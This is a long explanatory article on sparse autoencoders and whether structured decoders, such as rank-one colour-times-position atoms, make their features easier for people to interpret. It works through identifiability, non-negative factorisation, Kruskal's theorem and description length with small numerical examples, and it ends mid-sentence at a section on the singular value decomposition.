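# Do structured decoders make sparse autoencoder features more interpretable?

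## What is a sparse autoencoder's decoder, and what does giving it structure mean?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites each input as a sum of a few patterns from a long learned list. Researchers use SAEs mainly to study other neural networks, whose internal states are unlabelled lists of numbers. The SAE's decoder holds the patterns. In a standard SAE, a pattern can be any list of numbers of the right length. A structured decoder restricts the form of the patterns, for instance by building each one from a separate colour part and position part. Its designers hope this makes the patterns easier for people to interpret.

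### Activations and neurons

When an image or a sentence passes through a neural network, each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called the layer's activations. A vision transformer, the type of network behind many image models, cuts the picture into patches and keeps one list for each patch. In the version of DINOv2 (an image model from Meta) that several SAE studies use, each list has 768 numbers. Each position in the list is called a neuron.

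The obvious way to interpret a network is to take one neuron, collect the inputs that give it a high value and look for what they share. This works for some neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that has a high value at the word "blue" and stays near zero elsewhere. Changing its value pushes the network's output towards or away from blue things. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated things and that changing them affects the network's behaviour on all of those things.

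The usual explanation is superposition. A feature is a property of the input, such as "blue" or "dog's ear", and a network may need to represent far more features than it has neurons. It can do this if each feature gets a direction, meaning a particular mixture of neuron values. A space of 768 dimensions has room for many thousands of directions that are nearly at right angles, but each neuron then contributes to many of them. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis, and they cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. SAEs depend on the related assumption that an activation is roughly a sum of a few feature directions from a large set.

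### The encoder, the sparsity rule and the decoder

Call the activation x. The encoder multiplies x by a table of weights and adds an offset, which gives one score for each pattern in the SAE's list. A sparsity rule then sets most of the scores to zero. The resulting list z is the code, each number in it is a latent, and a latent is active when it is not zero. From the code the decoder computes a reconstruction:

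x̂ = b + Σ zᵢ dᵢ

Each dᵢ is an atom, the pattern the decoder adds when latent i is active, and b is a fixed offset. The atoms are the columns of a matrix D, called the dictionary. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the latent as *how much* of a unit is present and the atom as *what* the unit is. The literature often calls the latent itself a feature, which assumes that the latent tracks a single property of the input, though it may not.

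A dictionary usually has more atoms than x has entries. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies the method to networks that solve physics equations, uses 512 atoms for 128 neurons, so that features that share neurons can each have their own atom. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a much larger SAE, with 16 million latents, on GPT-4's activations.

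Two sparsity rules are common. The older one adds an L1 penalty to the training loss, which becomes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|. The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction. The second penalizes total latent activity, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. (Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number has zero gradient almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can't optimize it directly.) The other rule, TopK, keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.

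A tiny case shows all the parts at work. Let activations have three numbers, and let the dictionary have five atoms, each of length one:

- d₁ = (1, 0, 0)
- d₂ = (0, 1, 0)
- d₃ = (0, 0, 1)
- d₄ = (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- d₅ = (0.8, −0.6, 0)

The offset is b = (1, 1, 1) and the input is x = (2.28, 2.54, 4). Suppose the encoder subtracts b and scores how far the remainder, (1.28, 1.54, 3), points along each atom. (In a trained SAE the encoder has weights of its own, though Gao and colleagues start training from this arrangement.) The scores are 1.28, 1.54, 3, 2 and 0.1. TopK with k = 2 keeps the 3 and the 2, so the code is z = (0, 0, 3, 2, 0), and the decoder computes

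x̂ = (1, 1, 1) + 3 × (0, 0, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.2, 2.6, 4).

The squared error is 0.08² + 0.06² = 0.01. The first neuron in this example is polysemantic because atoms 1, 4 and 5 all write to it.

With an L1 penalty at λ = 0.1, the same code has a loss of 0.01 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.51. The code (1.28, 1.54, 3, 0, 0) would reproduce x exactly, but it has three active latents and a loss of 0.582, so the sparser code scores better. The penalty also shrinks every active latent. For example, atom 3 is at right angles to atom 4, so its best latent value minimises (3 − z)² + 0.1z, which gives 2.95 rather than 3. Gao and colleagues list this shrinkage among their reasons for preferring TopK.

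The example also shows why the atoms have length one. Doubling every atom and halving every latent would leave the reconstruction unchanged but cut the penalty from 0.5 to 0.25, without making the latents any sparser. Fixing the length of the atoms prevents this, and it also means that a larger latent always adds more of the pattern.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together over many inputs until the average loss stops falling. The loss does not measure whether the atoms mean anything to people. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could give practically every input its own atom and reconstruct perfectly, while being "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Real SAEs are nowhere near that limit, but many different dictionaries can fit the same data about equally well, and minimizing the loss does not select for readable ones.

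### SAEs on pixels and SAEs on activations

The input x does not have to come from a network. SAEs descend from sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied to natural photographs in 1996. Given only images and a sparsity requirement, their algorithm learned small oriented patterns like those that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026, *Structuring Sparsity*). Early SAEs also took pixels as input, and their latents captured things like edges (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026, *Position*).

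When an SAE takes pixels as input, each atom is a picture that anyone can look at. The SAE describes which shapes and colours recur in the images. It can't reveal how another network works, because no other network is involved.

An SAE trained on a network's activations describes that network, and each atom is a direction in the network's internal space. People can't interpret an atom by reading its 768 numbers, so researchers look at the images, or patches of images, that make the latent fire most strongly. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, found a latent for the image model CLIP that fires on the Brazilian flag, Rio de Janeiro and the pavement pattern of Copacabana beach, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The nearest latent they found for DINOv2 also fired on the Brazilian pictures, but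 in a large photo collection it fired most strongly on images of lamps. An SAE trained on pixels could not have revealed this difference between the two networks.

Structured decoders have been applied to both image pixels and model activations. *Tensor-SAE* (Ajay Shastry, Batra and colleagues, 2026) applies its colour-and-position atoms to the small photographs in CIFAR-10, while *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) constrains the atoms of SAEs that take the activations of large vision models as input. Success with pixels is weak evidence about activations, because the data are different and so is the way a person views an atom.

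### Where structure can sit

A constraint on an SAE is an inductive bias, an assumption that makes training more likely to reach some solutions than others that fit the data equally well. Designers can add a constraint in several places.

**Inside each atom.** Suppose an atom is a small grey image, a table of brightness values with rows and columns. Take one vector u with a number for each row and another, v, with a number for each column, and let the entry in row r and column c be u_r × v_c. This table is the outer product of u and v. With u = (0, 1, 1) and v = (1, 1, 0) it is

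| | column 1 | column 2 | column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| row 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| row 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

which is a bright square in the lower left corner. The rank of a table is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it. The square has rank one. A 2 × 2 table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has rank two, because no single pair of vectors can produce it. Colour adds a third vector, and the entry becomes colour × row × column. An atom of this form is rank-one, or separable. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, a free atom has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 adjustable numbers and a rank-one atom has 3 + 32 + 32 = 67.

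A designer can also give the dictionary as a whole structure by building its atoms from shared parts. In a standard SAE, the atoms are independent and each can lie anywhere in the space. In the archetypal SAE, every atom is a weighted average of activations from the data, D = WA, where the rows of A are the activations and the weights in W are nonnegative and sum to one for each atom. *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability* (2025) describes a hypothetical version in which the atoms for "red" and "blue" share a component for "colour" and differ only in a smaller component. Both schemes constrain how the atoms relate to each other, though an individual atom may still look as complicated as one in a standard SAE.

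*Separable Dictionary Learning* (2013) combines these two ideas. It keeps one small dictionary for the vertical axis of an image patch and one for the horizontal, and forms an atom from every pairing of a vertical and a horizontal pattern. For patches of 8 × 8 pixels, two dictionaries of 16 patterns each, with 8 numbers per pattern, take 256 numbers in total and produce 256 separable atoms. Storing 256 atoms without this structure would take 16,384 numbers.

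**In the code.** The atoms can be left unconstrained while a rule determines which of them may be active together. Fel and colleagues group atoms into blocks that switch on and off as units, and select which blocks to activate by their overall strength. If atoms 4 and 5 of the numerical example formed a block, switching on atom 4 would also switch on atom 5, restoring the component of 0.1 that TopK discarded.

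*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that an encoder's sparsity rule is an assumption about the data. A latent with a plain ReLU (a function that replaces negative scores with zero) fires for everything on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits features that a flat boundary can separate from the rest. Under TopK, only the k latents with the highest scores fire. This allows regions of other shapes, but every input gets the same number of active latents whether its features are simple or not. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that SAEs with different encoders find different features in the same activations and are not interchangeable.

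Strictly speaking, a decoder is structured only if its atoms or dictionary are constrained. The code and the encoder still matter when testing such a decoder, because an experimenter who changes the decoder and the sparsity rule together cannot tell which change improved the features. Other proposals leave the atoms as they are but no longer just sum them. *PolySAE* (2026) adds terms for interactions between latents, so two features together can contribute something that neither contributes alone.

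### What "low-rank" can mean

Papers on structured decoders use the phrase "low-rank" constantly, and for different things.

The dictionary D is a matrix, and if its rank is r, all its atoms lie in an r-dimensional space and the decoder cannot reproduce anything outside that space, apart from the fixed offset. The archetypal construction sets such a limit, since the rank of WA cannot exceed that of A. Exact rank is a coarse measure, so Fel and colleagues also report softer measures of how many dimensions the atoms fill. For 2,000 atoms on DINOv2, the stable rank is 141.6 with a TopK SAE and 5.89 with their relaxed archetypal SAE, which lets atoms stray slightly from the averages. The effective rank, another soft measure, is much closer for the two, at 372 and 310. A single dominant direction is enough to lower the stable rank. They prefer lower figures because a more organised dictionary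 could be more interpretable, which is a reasonable expectation, but these ranks do not measure interpretability.

Low rank can also describe a single atom, reshaped as an image. This has almost nothing to do with the rank of the dictionary. If each atom is a single bright pixel, every atom has rank one, but together they can combine to form any image, so the dictionary has the highest rank possible. A dictionary of a thousand different mixtures of the same two photographs has rank two, yet nearly every atom in it is as intricate as a photograph. *Robust Kronecker Component Analysis* (2018) makes the two choices for different reasons. It uses a low-rank dictionary because the observations are themselves low-rank, and separable atoms to preserve the spatial arrangement and keep the computation manageable.

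The rank of an atom only makes sense if its numbers are arranged in a grid. Images have one, with axes for height, width and colour, but the 768 numbers of an activation do not, so anyone who wants rank-one atoms there must find or invent one. Depth is one natural extra axis. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that takes activations from several layers of a network at once and has, for each latent, one atom per layer. Its decoder weights form a three-way array of neurons, latents and layers, and *fmxcoders* (2026) writes that array as a product of smaller ones. This low-rank factorisation makes the layers share parameters, but it does not make any individual atom look simple.

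Finally, a feature can occupy a low-dimensional subspace. Hue, for example, is circular, so representing it takes a block of two atoms rather than one. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) writes the activation as a sum over the active blocks, x = Σ z_g D_g + ε, where D_g contains the few directions of block g, z_g gives the coordinates within that block, and ε is noise. The code is sparse across blocks but dense within each active block. Each feature is low-dimensional, but the dictionary as a whole may span the entire space.

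### Three things "more interpretable" can claim

The modest claim is that the atoms look simpler. Anyone can check this from the weights alone by measuring an atom's rank or how concentrated it is in one part of the image. The claim is partly true by construction, for example when the decoder permits only rank-one atoms.

A second claim is that edits have predictable effects. To edit a latent, a researcher changes its value, decodes again, and adds back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, write the result as h′ = h + D(z′ − z), where h is the activation. Raising the fourth latent of the numerical example from 2 to 3 moves the activation by exactly d₄, from (2.28, 2.54, 4) to (2.88, 3.34, 4). This holds for every decoder that adds up fixed atoms, structured or not. For a pixel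 SAE, structure can change whether the edit looks like something a person would want, such as a patch of the image turning redder. For an SAE on activations, the open question is how the edit affects the rest of the network's processing. When Stevens and colleagues suppressed latents for "sand" or "grass", the labels of those regions changed while the rest of the scene kept its labels. Even a successful edit can mislead researchers about how the network normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that changed a model's answer through a route that had been dormant until then.

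The third claim is that people understand the features better, which does not follow from the other two. A plain green rectangle is a very simple atom, but its latent might fire on lawns, billiard tables and frogs, and someone who saw only the rectangle would not predict any of these. An atom shaped like a face is more complicated, but people can easily name it. Some features may have no name, since Barez and colleagues allow that a network may consistently use concepts that match no human category.

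Evidence for this third claim has to come from how well people do on inputs they have not yet seen, because a few strongly activating examples will suggest some label for almost anything. Automated scoring has the same problem. Gao and colleagues describe a language model feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scored highly, although it also covered every other use of the word.

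## Why might a constrained decoder give features that people can read?

The case for structured decoders is an argument about inductive bias, and it needs three premises:

1. Good reconstruction and a sparse code do not settle which dictionary an SAE learns, so something else has to.
2. If a constraint matches the way the data arose, the dictionary that satisfies it consists of the data's true parts.
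3. People can read a part more easily when it consists of a few numbers along axes with names, such as colour and height.

Even if SAEs need a further constraint, colour-times-position may not be the right one. An SAE could also find the true parts without those parts meaning anything to a person.

### Many dictionaries fit the same data

Researchers can test the first premise by training the same SAE twice with different random seeds, which set the starting weights. If the data determined the dictionary, both runs would learn the same atoms, but often they don't. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one part of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, and found that different seeds shared only 30% of the features. TopK SAEs differed more between seeds than SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at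 the same sparsity.

The share of features that are stable across seeds depends heavily on the settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, after a billion training tokens (words or pieces of words), about 64% of features were stable with k = 64, about 56% with k = 128 and almost none with k = 256. With k = 64 or 128, stability rose during training. Some of the disagreement between runs therefore probably comes from stopping training too early, and an unstable feature does not always mean that different dictionaries are equally good.

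Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that unstable features, which rarely reappear individually across training runs, lie together in low-dimensional subspaces that do reappear. Two runs may learn the same plane but different axes within it. A constraint on the atoms could determine which axes are learned, though the gain may be modest because unstable features also had little individual effect on the network.

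Theory gives a reason to expect such ties. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, studied disentanglement, which means learning a code in which each number tracks one factor behind the data, such as an object's size or colour. They proved that without labels this is impossible unless the method has inductive biases. The idea is easiest to see with two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, that both follow the standard normal distribution. Define

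w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The variables w₁ and w₂ are also independent and standard normal. Anyone with a program that makes images from z can rewrite it to take w instead and produce the same images with the same probabilities. If z₁ is size and z₂ is colour, then w₁ and w₂ each mix the two, and nobody can tell which pair is the real one from the images alone, however many they have. The theorem extends this to any continuous distribution with independent factors.

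Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the seed. They conclude that a model needs the biases to settle on one solution, and that the biases have to suit the data for that solution to be the right one.

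An SAE is less exposed to this problem than the models in that study because it already has two strong biases. Its decoder can only add up atoms, and only a few latents may be active. If z₁ and z₂ are never both non-zero, the data form a cross. The rotated pair then needs two active latents wherever the original pair needs one, so sparsity favours the original axes. If both factors are nearly always active, the data fill the plane and sparsity no longer favours those axes. This may partly explain why so few features were stable with 256 active latents.

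A structured decoder constrains only the atoms, so the codes can still be ambiguous. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an SAE identifiable if independent runs give nearly the same atoms and nearly the same codes, apart from the atoms' order and sign. They prove that runs can agree on the atoms but not on the codes. For example, in the five-atom dictionary of the previous section, leaving the offset aside, the point (1.4, 0.2, 0) equals both d₄ + d₅ and 1.4 d₁ + 0.2 d₂. Both codes are exact and have two active latents. People label a latent by looking at the inputs that make it fire, so they could give the same atom different labels if two runs encode such points differently.

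Nelson and colleagues observed this in pairs of TopK SAEs on DINOv2. When they matched up the atoms, they found an average cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means the same direction. But only about 27 of the 40 latents active on a given input were the same in both runs.

Nelson and colleagues also made SAEs more stable without restricting the form of the atoms, by allowing latents to be negative. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the share of latents active in both runs, out of those active in either, rose from 0.40 to 0.63. Accuracy at detecting concepts chosen in advance went from 0.909 to 0.906. The first premise is therefore sound, but it does not favour a structured decoder over other remedies, and in this test greater stability did not improve the features.

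### When a constraint finds the true parts

The classic precedent for the second premise is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). It arranges images as the columns of a matrix V and approximates V as WH, where the columns of W are patterns and H contains the amount of each pattern in each image. Without a constraint there are infinitely many solutions, because WQ and Q⁻¹H have the same product as W and H for any invertible matrix Q. NMF requires every entry of W and H to be zero or positive, so patterns can add together but can't cancel each other. *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* (Lee and Seung, 1999) applied NMF to photographs of faces, and the patterns it learned resembled parts of faces.

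Non-negativity alone does not always single out one set of parts. For example, three images of two pixels each, with brightnesses (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1), could be sums of the parts (1, 0) and (0, 1), one for each pixel. They could also be sums of the parts (2, 1) and (1, 2), because a third of each gives (1, 1). If the images (3, 0) and (0, 3) are added, only the single-pixel parts still work, because (2, 1) and (1, 2) each light both pixels.

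Donoho and Stodden (2003), in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, proved more generally that the solution is unique if the data spread far enough across the boundary of the non-negative region, where some pixels are dark. For images of objects with movable parts, they give two conditions, separated support and factorial sampling. In drawings of a figure with four limbs that can each take four positions, separated support means that each limb position lights some pixel that no other part lights. Factorial sampling means that all 4⁴ = 256 combinations occur in the data. If the two arms always moved together, NMF could return them as a single part, and the drawings would contain no evidence that the arms were separate.

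Ordinary photographs rarely meet these conditions, because objects overlap and many combinations never occur. NMF's non-negativity constraint still makes physical sense for images, since brightness cannot be negative.

Earlier work used separable atoms for reasons other than interpretability. *Separable Dictionary Learning*, which builds atoms from every pairing of a vertical and a horizontal pattern, used them to reduce computation. Ordinary dictionary learning required so much computation that it could only handle small image patches, and separable atoms made larger patches practical.

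Statisticians call a dictionary of all such pairings Kronecker-structured. A lower bound in *Minimax Lower Bounds for Kronecker-Structured Dictionary Learning* (Shakeri, Bajwa and Sarwate, 2016) suggests that learning one may also take far fewer samples than learning free atoms. *Identifiability of Kronecker-structured Dictionaries for Tensor Data* (Shakeri, Sarwate and Bajwa, 2017) gives conditions under which the small dictionary for each axis can be recovered. The number of samples for an axis grows as m p³/ε², where m is the length of the axis, p is the number of patterns along it and ε is the tolerated error. The overall number is the largest across the axes.

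For patches of 8 × 8 pixels with 16 patterns per axis, m p³ is 8 × 16³ = 32,768. Treating the patch as one axis of 64 numbers with 256 patterns gives 64 × 256³, or about 1.07 billion, which is roughly 33,000 times as large. These figures are growth rates rather than actual sample sizes.

The guarantee assumes that a separable dictionary generated the data, which is uncertain for photographs. It is also local, meaning that a good solution exists close to the true one, but training might never get near it. A bank of rank-one atoms in an SAE also differs from a separable dictionary, because each atom has its own vectors and the bank doesn't contain every pairing of them.

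### What Kruskal's theorem guarantees

A different uniqueness result covers sums of arbitrary rank-one pieces. Panagakis, Kossaifi and colleagues (2021), in *Tensor Methods in Computer Vision and Deep Learning*, note that factorisations of two-way tables are not unique, while for arrays with three or more axes the decomposition into rank-one pieces is unique under mild assumptions. Joseph Kruskal gave a precise condition in 1977. Suppose that a three-way array X is exactly a sum of R rank-one pieces,

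X = a₁ ∘ b₁ ∘ c₁ + … + a_R ∘ b_R ∘ c_R,

where ∘ is the outer product. Put the vectors a₁ to a_R side by side as the columns of a matrix A, and do the same for B and C. The k-rank of A, written k_A, is the largest number k such that *every* choice of k columns is linearly independent, which means that no column in the choice is a combination of the others. Kruskal proved that if

k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2R + 2,

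then no other set of R rank-one pieces adds up to X. The order of the pieces remains free, and so does the scale of the vectors within a piece, because doubling a₁ and halving b₁ changes nothing.

For a single colour image, A holds the colours, B the row patterns and C the column patterns. Neither k_B nor k_C can exceed R, so the condition requires k_A to be at least 2, which means no two pieces can have the same colour. Two grey pieces break the condition, and uniqueness does fail in that case. For example, a 2 × 2 grey image with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere is the sum of two bright dots. It is also the sum of a flat patch, with ½ everywhere, and a chequerboard, with ½ on the diagonal and −½ off it. All four pieces have rank one.

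An SAE also has to reuse one bank of atoms for all images. Stacking the training images gives a four-way array whose fourth axis is the image number. An atom's vector along that axis lists its latent's value on each image. With four axes, the atoms are guaranteed to be unique if the four k-ranks add up to at least 2R + 3, where R is the number of atoms. For colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, the k-ranks for colour, height and width are at most 3, 32 and 32, and the k-rank for the latents is at most R. The condition therefore fails for any bank of more than 64 atoms, and SAE dictionaries are usually much larger. These larger banks can still be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

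The theorem also assumes an exact sum, whereas an SAE only approximates its input. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the pieces are unique. A round face, for example, does not have rank one, so its rank-one pieces might be unique without matching any part of the face. The theorem also does not apply to the 768 numbers of a DINOv2 activation until someone chooses axes along which to arrange them.

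Height, width and colour may not be the right axes for photographs. Panagakis and colleagues distinguish the grid on which a camera records an image from the factors that produce the image, such as lighting, pose and the identity of a face. Both have a multi-way structure, but turning a head does not correspond to changing a row or column vector. Rank-one pixel atoms match the grid, while the parts a person would name may depend more on the other factors.

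### Each SAE finds concepts of the shape it assumes

Modern SAEs give direct evidence that a bias causes problems when it doesn't fit the data. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur and colleagues argue that a latent can track a concept cleanly only if the concept occupies a region whose shape the encoder's sparsity rule allows. An SAE will miss concepts with other shapes or mix them together.

Two tests used clusters of points to stand in for concepts. The first scored latents by F1, which reaches 1 when a latent fires on every member of a cluster and on nothing else. With a ReLU encoder, the best latents scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but never more than 0.5 on one that no line could separate. In the second test, five clusters filled subspaces of between 6 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger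 than the cluster's dimension.

Hindupur and colleagues then designed an encoder, SpaDE, to suit both kinds of data. It measures the distance from an input to a set of learned prototypes, and the number of active latents can vary between inputs. Its best latents scored 1 on both clusters in the first test. On DINOv2 activations for ten classes of photograph, SpaDE's best latents scored highest in every class and reached 1 for a few, including the French horn and the tench, a fish.

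The artificial clusters were designed to expose particular weaknesses, so they are weak evidence of how common such concepts are in real networks. The photograph test is more realistic, but it used only 200 latents, and a latent that matches a class label may still be hard for a person to read. SpaDE also relies on its own assumption, that distance separates concepts, and its designers do not claim that it is best in general.

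All the SAEs in these experiments had ordinary decoders, so the results concern encoders and apply to structured decoders only by analogy. The analogy is close in at least one respect, because a decoder with only rank-one atoms can never learn an atom of another form. A structured decoder also still needs an encoder, whose assumptions add to the decoder's. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that the usual plot of reconstruction error against sparsity cannot show which concepts an SAE can find.

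### Is a short description a readable one?

Even true parts may be hard to read. The third premise relies on the idea that people find short descriptions easier to read, so 67 numbers along three named axes should be easier than 3,072 unordered numbers.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, turn this idea into a way to choose between SAEs. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the decoder once and then a code for each input, and the description length is the total number of bits. Among SAEs that reconstruct the activations accurately enough, the minimum-description-length principle selects the one with the smallest total. If L₀ latents are active out of D, and each value takes B bits, a code takes at most about

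L₀ (B + log₂ D)

bits, where log₂ D is the cost of saying which latent is active. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 65 active latents out of 25,000 and 7 bits per value, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 neuron values directly would take 5,376 bits. Giving every possible input its own latent would take 13,993, because the latent's number would be so long.

Description length and sparsity can favour different latents. Suppose that features A and B are independent and each occurs in 10% of inputs. An SAE could have one latent for each, with an average of 0.2 active latents and a description length of 0.938 bits per input. Or it could have three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both". This is sparser, with 0.19 active latents, but the description length rises to 0.954 bits. A sparsity penalty therefore favours splitting the features, even though leaving them whole gives a shorter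 description. If A and B nearly always occurred together, adding a latent for "both" would shorten the description.

The main experiment used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs with equal reconstruction error. Dictionaries with few atoms and many active latents learned small fragments of digits, while those with many atoms and few active latents learned something close to whole digits. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits could share. This is encouraging, because strokes are a sensible way to break up a digit, but the researchers judged the strokes more interpretable themselves, without outside raters.

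The theory supports structured decoders less than it seems to, because the sender transmits the decoder only once, so its size matters little when there are many inputs. In a dictionary of 1,024 atoms for 32 × 32 colour images, making every atom rank-one saves about 3.1 million numbers, or 21.5 million bits at 7 bits each. But if the simpler atoms fit the images less well, the SAE will need more of them per image, and each extra active latent takes 7 + 10 = 17 bits. Over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the saving would offset about 25 extra latents per image. Over a billion inputs, it would offset one extra latent in every 800 or so inputs. On data sets of that size, simpler atoms shorten the total description only if the SAE needs almost no extra latents.

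The case for structure in the code is stronger. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider a tree in which a latent for "bird" can be active only when the latent for "animal" is active. When no animal is present, nothing about birds has to be sent. They show that such a code is always shorter than one with separate latents for "bird" and "other animal".

A description can also be short in bits but hard for people to understand, because its length depends on the language used. A rank-one pattern with an irregular row profile takes few numbers to specify but may have no name, while a face takes many numbers to specify in pixels but only one word to name. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they treat latents and atoms as explanations in themselves, and that strictly someone would still have to translate them into natural language. Named axes help with only part of this translation,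 since they describe the atom but not the inputs that activate it.

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose another requirement, independent additivity, under which the explanation of several active latents should be the sum of their separate explanations. Without it, a reader would have to learn what every combination of latents means. They point out that any decoder that adds up fixed atoms satisfies this requirement, so structured decoders have no advantage here. Constrained atoms may even do worse in practice. In the 2 × 2 image above, "flat patch" plus "chequerboard" makes a diagonal line. The arithmetic is additive, but nobody who read the two labels separately would think of a diagonal. Individual atoms become less informative to a reader as the decoder more often has to build shapes from atoms that partly cancel.

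Research on disentanglement also gives reason for caution. Locatello and colleagues found that disentanglement methods enforced the statistical property that their losses encouraged. However, higher disentanglement scores did not reliably reduce the number of examples a later classifier needed, which was one of the expected benefits. The study did not test whether people could interpret the codes.

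### What a mismatched constraint does

Even when a constraint does not suit the data, training produces a dictionary with the required form. The structure a researcher sees in it may then come from the constraint alone.

A standard SAE can show no hierarchy among its latents even when the network represents one. Suppose a network represents "dog" and "labrador" as two directions at right angles, and a labrador activates both with strength 1. Using one latent for each direction gives an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent whose atom, or decoder direction, points halfway between them reproduces the same activation with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) proves that an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that fires only while another is active, unless their atoms point in the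 same direction. The "dog" latent therefore either stops firing on labradors, which is feature absorption, or is replaced by separate latents for different kinds of dog, which is feature splitting. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE trained on GPT-2 small and found no violation.

Assumptions about time have a similar effect. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) show that the SAE loss treats each token's code as independent of the others. But in the language models they studied, the preceding 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of an activation's variance. They also prove that if activations vary smoothly in at least as many dimensions as the SAE has active latents, an accurate SAE has to switch between different sets of latents for neighbouring points. Someone reading the latents would then see separate categories, even though the network represents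 a continuum.

The same risk is easier to see in a rank-one decoder, because its atoms have a neat colour and position structure whatever images it is trained on. To check whether that structure comes from the data, one could rearrange the pixels of every image in the same random order and train again. This should make no difference to an SAE with free atoms and an unrestricted encoder, since its atoms can be rearranged to match. A rank-one decoder should reconstruct the scrambled images noticeably worse than the originals. If it reconstructs both equally well, its neat atoms are not evidence that the images contain such parts.

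## What can a rank-one image atom draw, and what can it not?

Whether a rank-one decoder suits photographs depends on the shapes its atoms can take. For a 32 × 32 pixel colour image, we can work out much about these shapes with algebra before any training. A rank-one atom can match a horizontal bar or a soft round spot exactly, but can capture only about 3% of a thin diagonal line.

### Three vectors and their products

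In a rank-one atom, the entry in colour channel c (red, green or blue), row i and column j is

A[c, i, j] = u_c × v_i × w_j.

The 3 numbers in u set the colour, the 32 in v set the strength of each row, and the 32 in w set the strength of each column. Every row is therefore a multiple of w, and every pixel has the same colour, apart from its strength and sign.

Any two rows and two columns cross at four pixels. Within a colour channel of a rank-one atom, multiplying the two pixels on one diagonal of this rectangle gives the same result as multiplying the other two:

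A[c, i, j] × A[c, k, l] = A[c, i, l] × A[c, k, j].

A rank-one atom can have bright spots at all four corners of a rectangle, but it can't have them at two opposite corners while the other two are dark.

A rank-one atom has 67 weights, about 46 times fewer than the 3,072 in a free atom. A dictionary of 1,024 free atoms has 3,145,728 weights, enough for 46,951 rank-one atoms. The difference is smaller if the encoder still has its own 3,072 weights for each latent. Each latent then uses 3,139 weights in total instead of 6,144, so the same number of weights is enough for slightly less than twice as many latents.

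The atom also doesn't fully determine its three vectors. *Tensor Decompositions and Applications* (Kolda and Bader, 2008) points out that multiplying them by α, β and γ leaves the atom unchanged as long as αβγ = 1. For example, reversing the signs of both the colour vector and the row vector has no effect, so the colour vector alone doesn't show whether the atom adds red or removes it. One remedy is to give every vector length one and make the largest entry of v and of w positive, so that u carries the sign. But if v or w changes sign partway across the image, the atom still adds the colour in some places and subtracts it in others.

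### Shapes that fit exactly

To make a red bar, set u = (1, 0, 0), let v be 1 on rows 15 and 16 and 0 elsewhere, and let w be 1 on columns 6 to 27. A rectangular patch of any single colour works the same way. So does a soft round blob, because a Gaussian bell curve in two dimensions is the product of two one-dimensional ones:

exp(−(x² + y²)/2s²) = exp(−x²/2s²) × exp(−y²/2s²).

Widening one of the two curves stretches the blob horizontally or vertically. Vertical stripes, horizontal stripes, and a chequerboard whose squares alternate between a positive value and its negative also have rank one. A chequerboard of bright and blank squares has rank two.

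A plus sign needs two atoms because the rows that cross its horizontal arm have a different profile from the others. The rank of a grey image is the number of independent row profiles it contains, where independent means that none is a combination of the others.

### How much one atom captures

The singular value decomposition (SVD) measures how far an image is from having rank one. It writes any grey image M as

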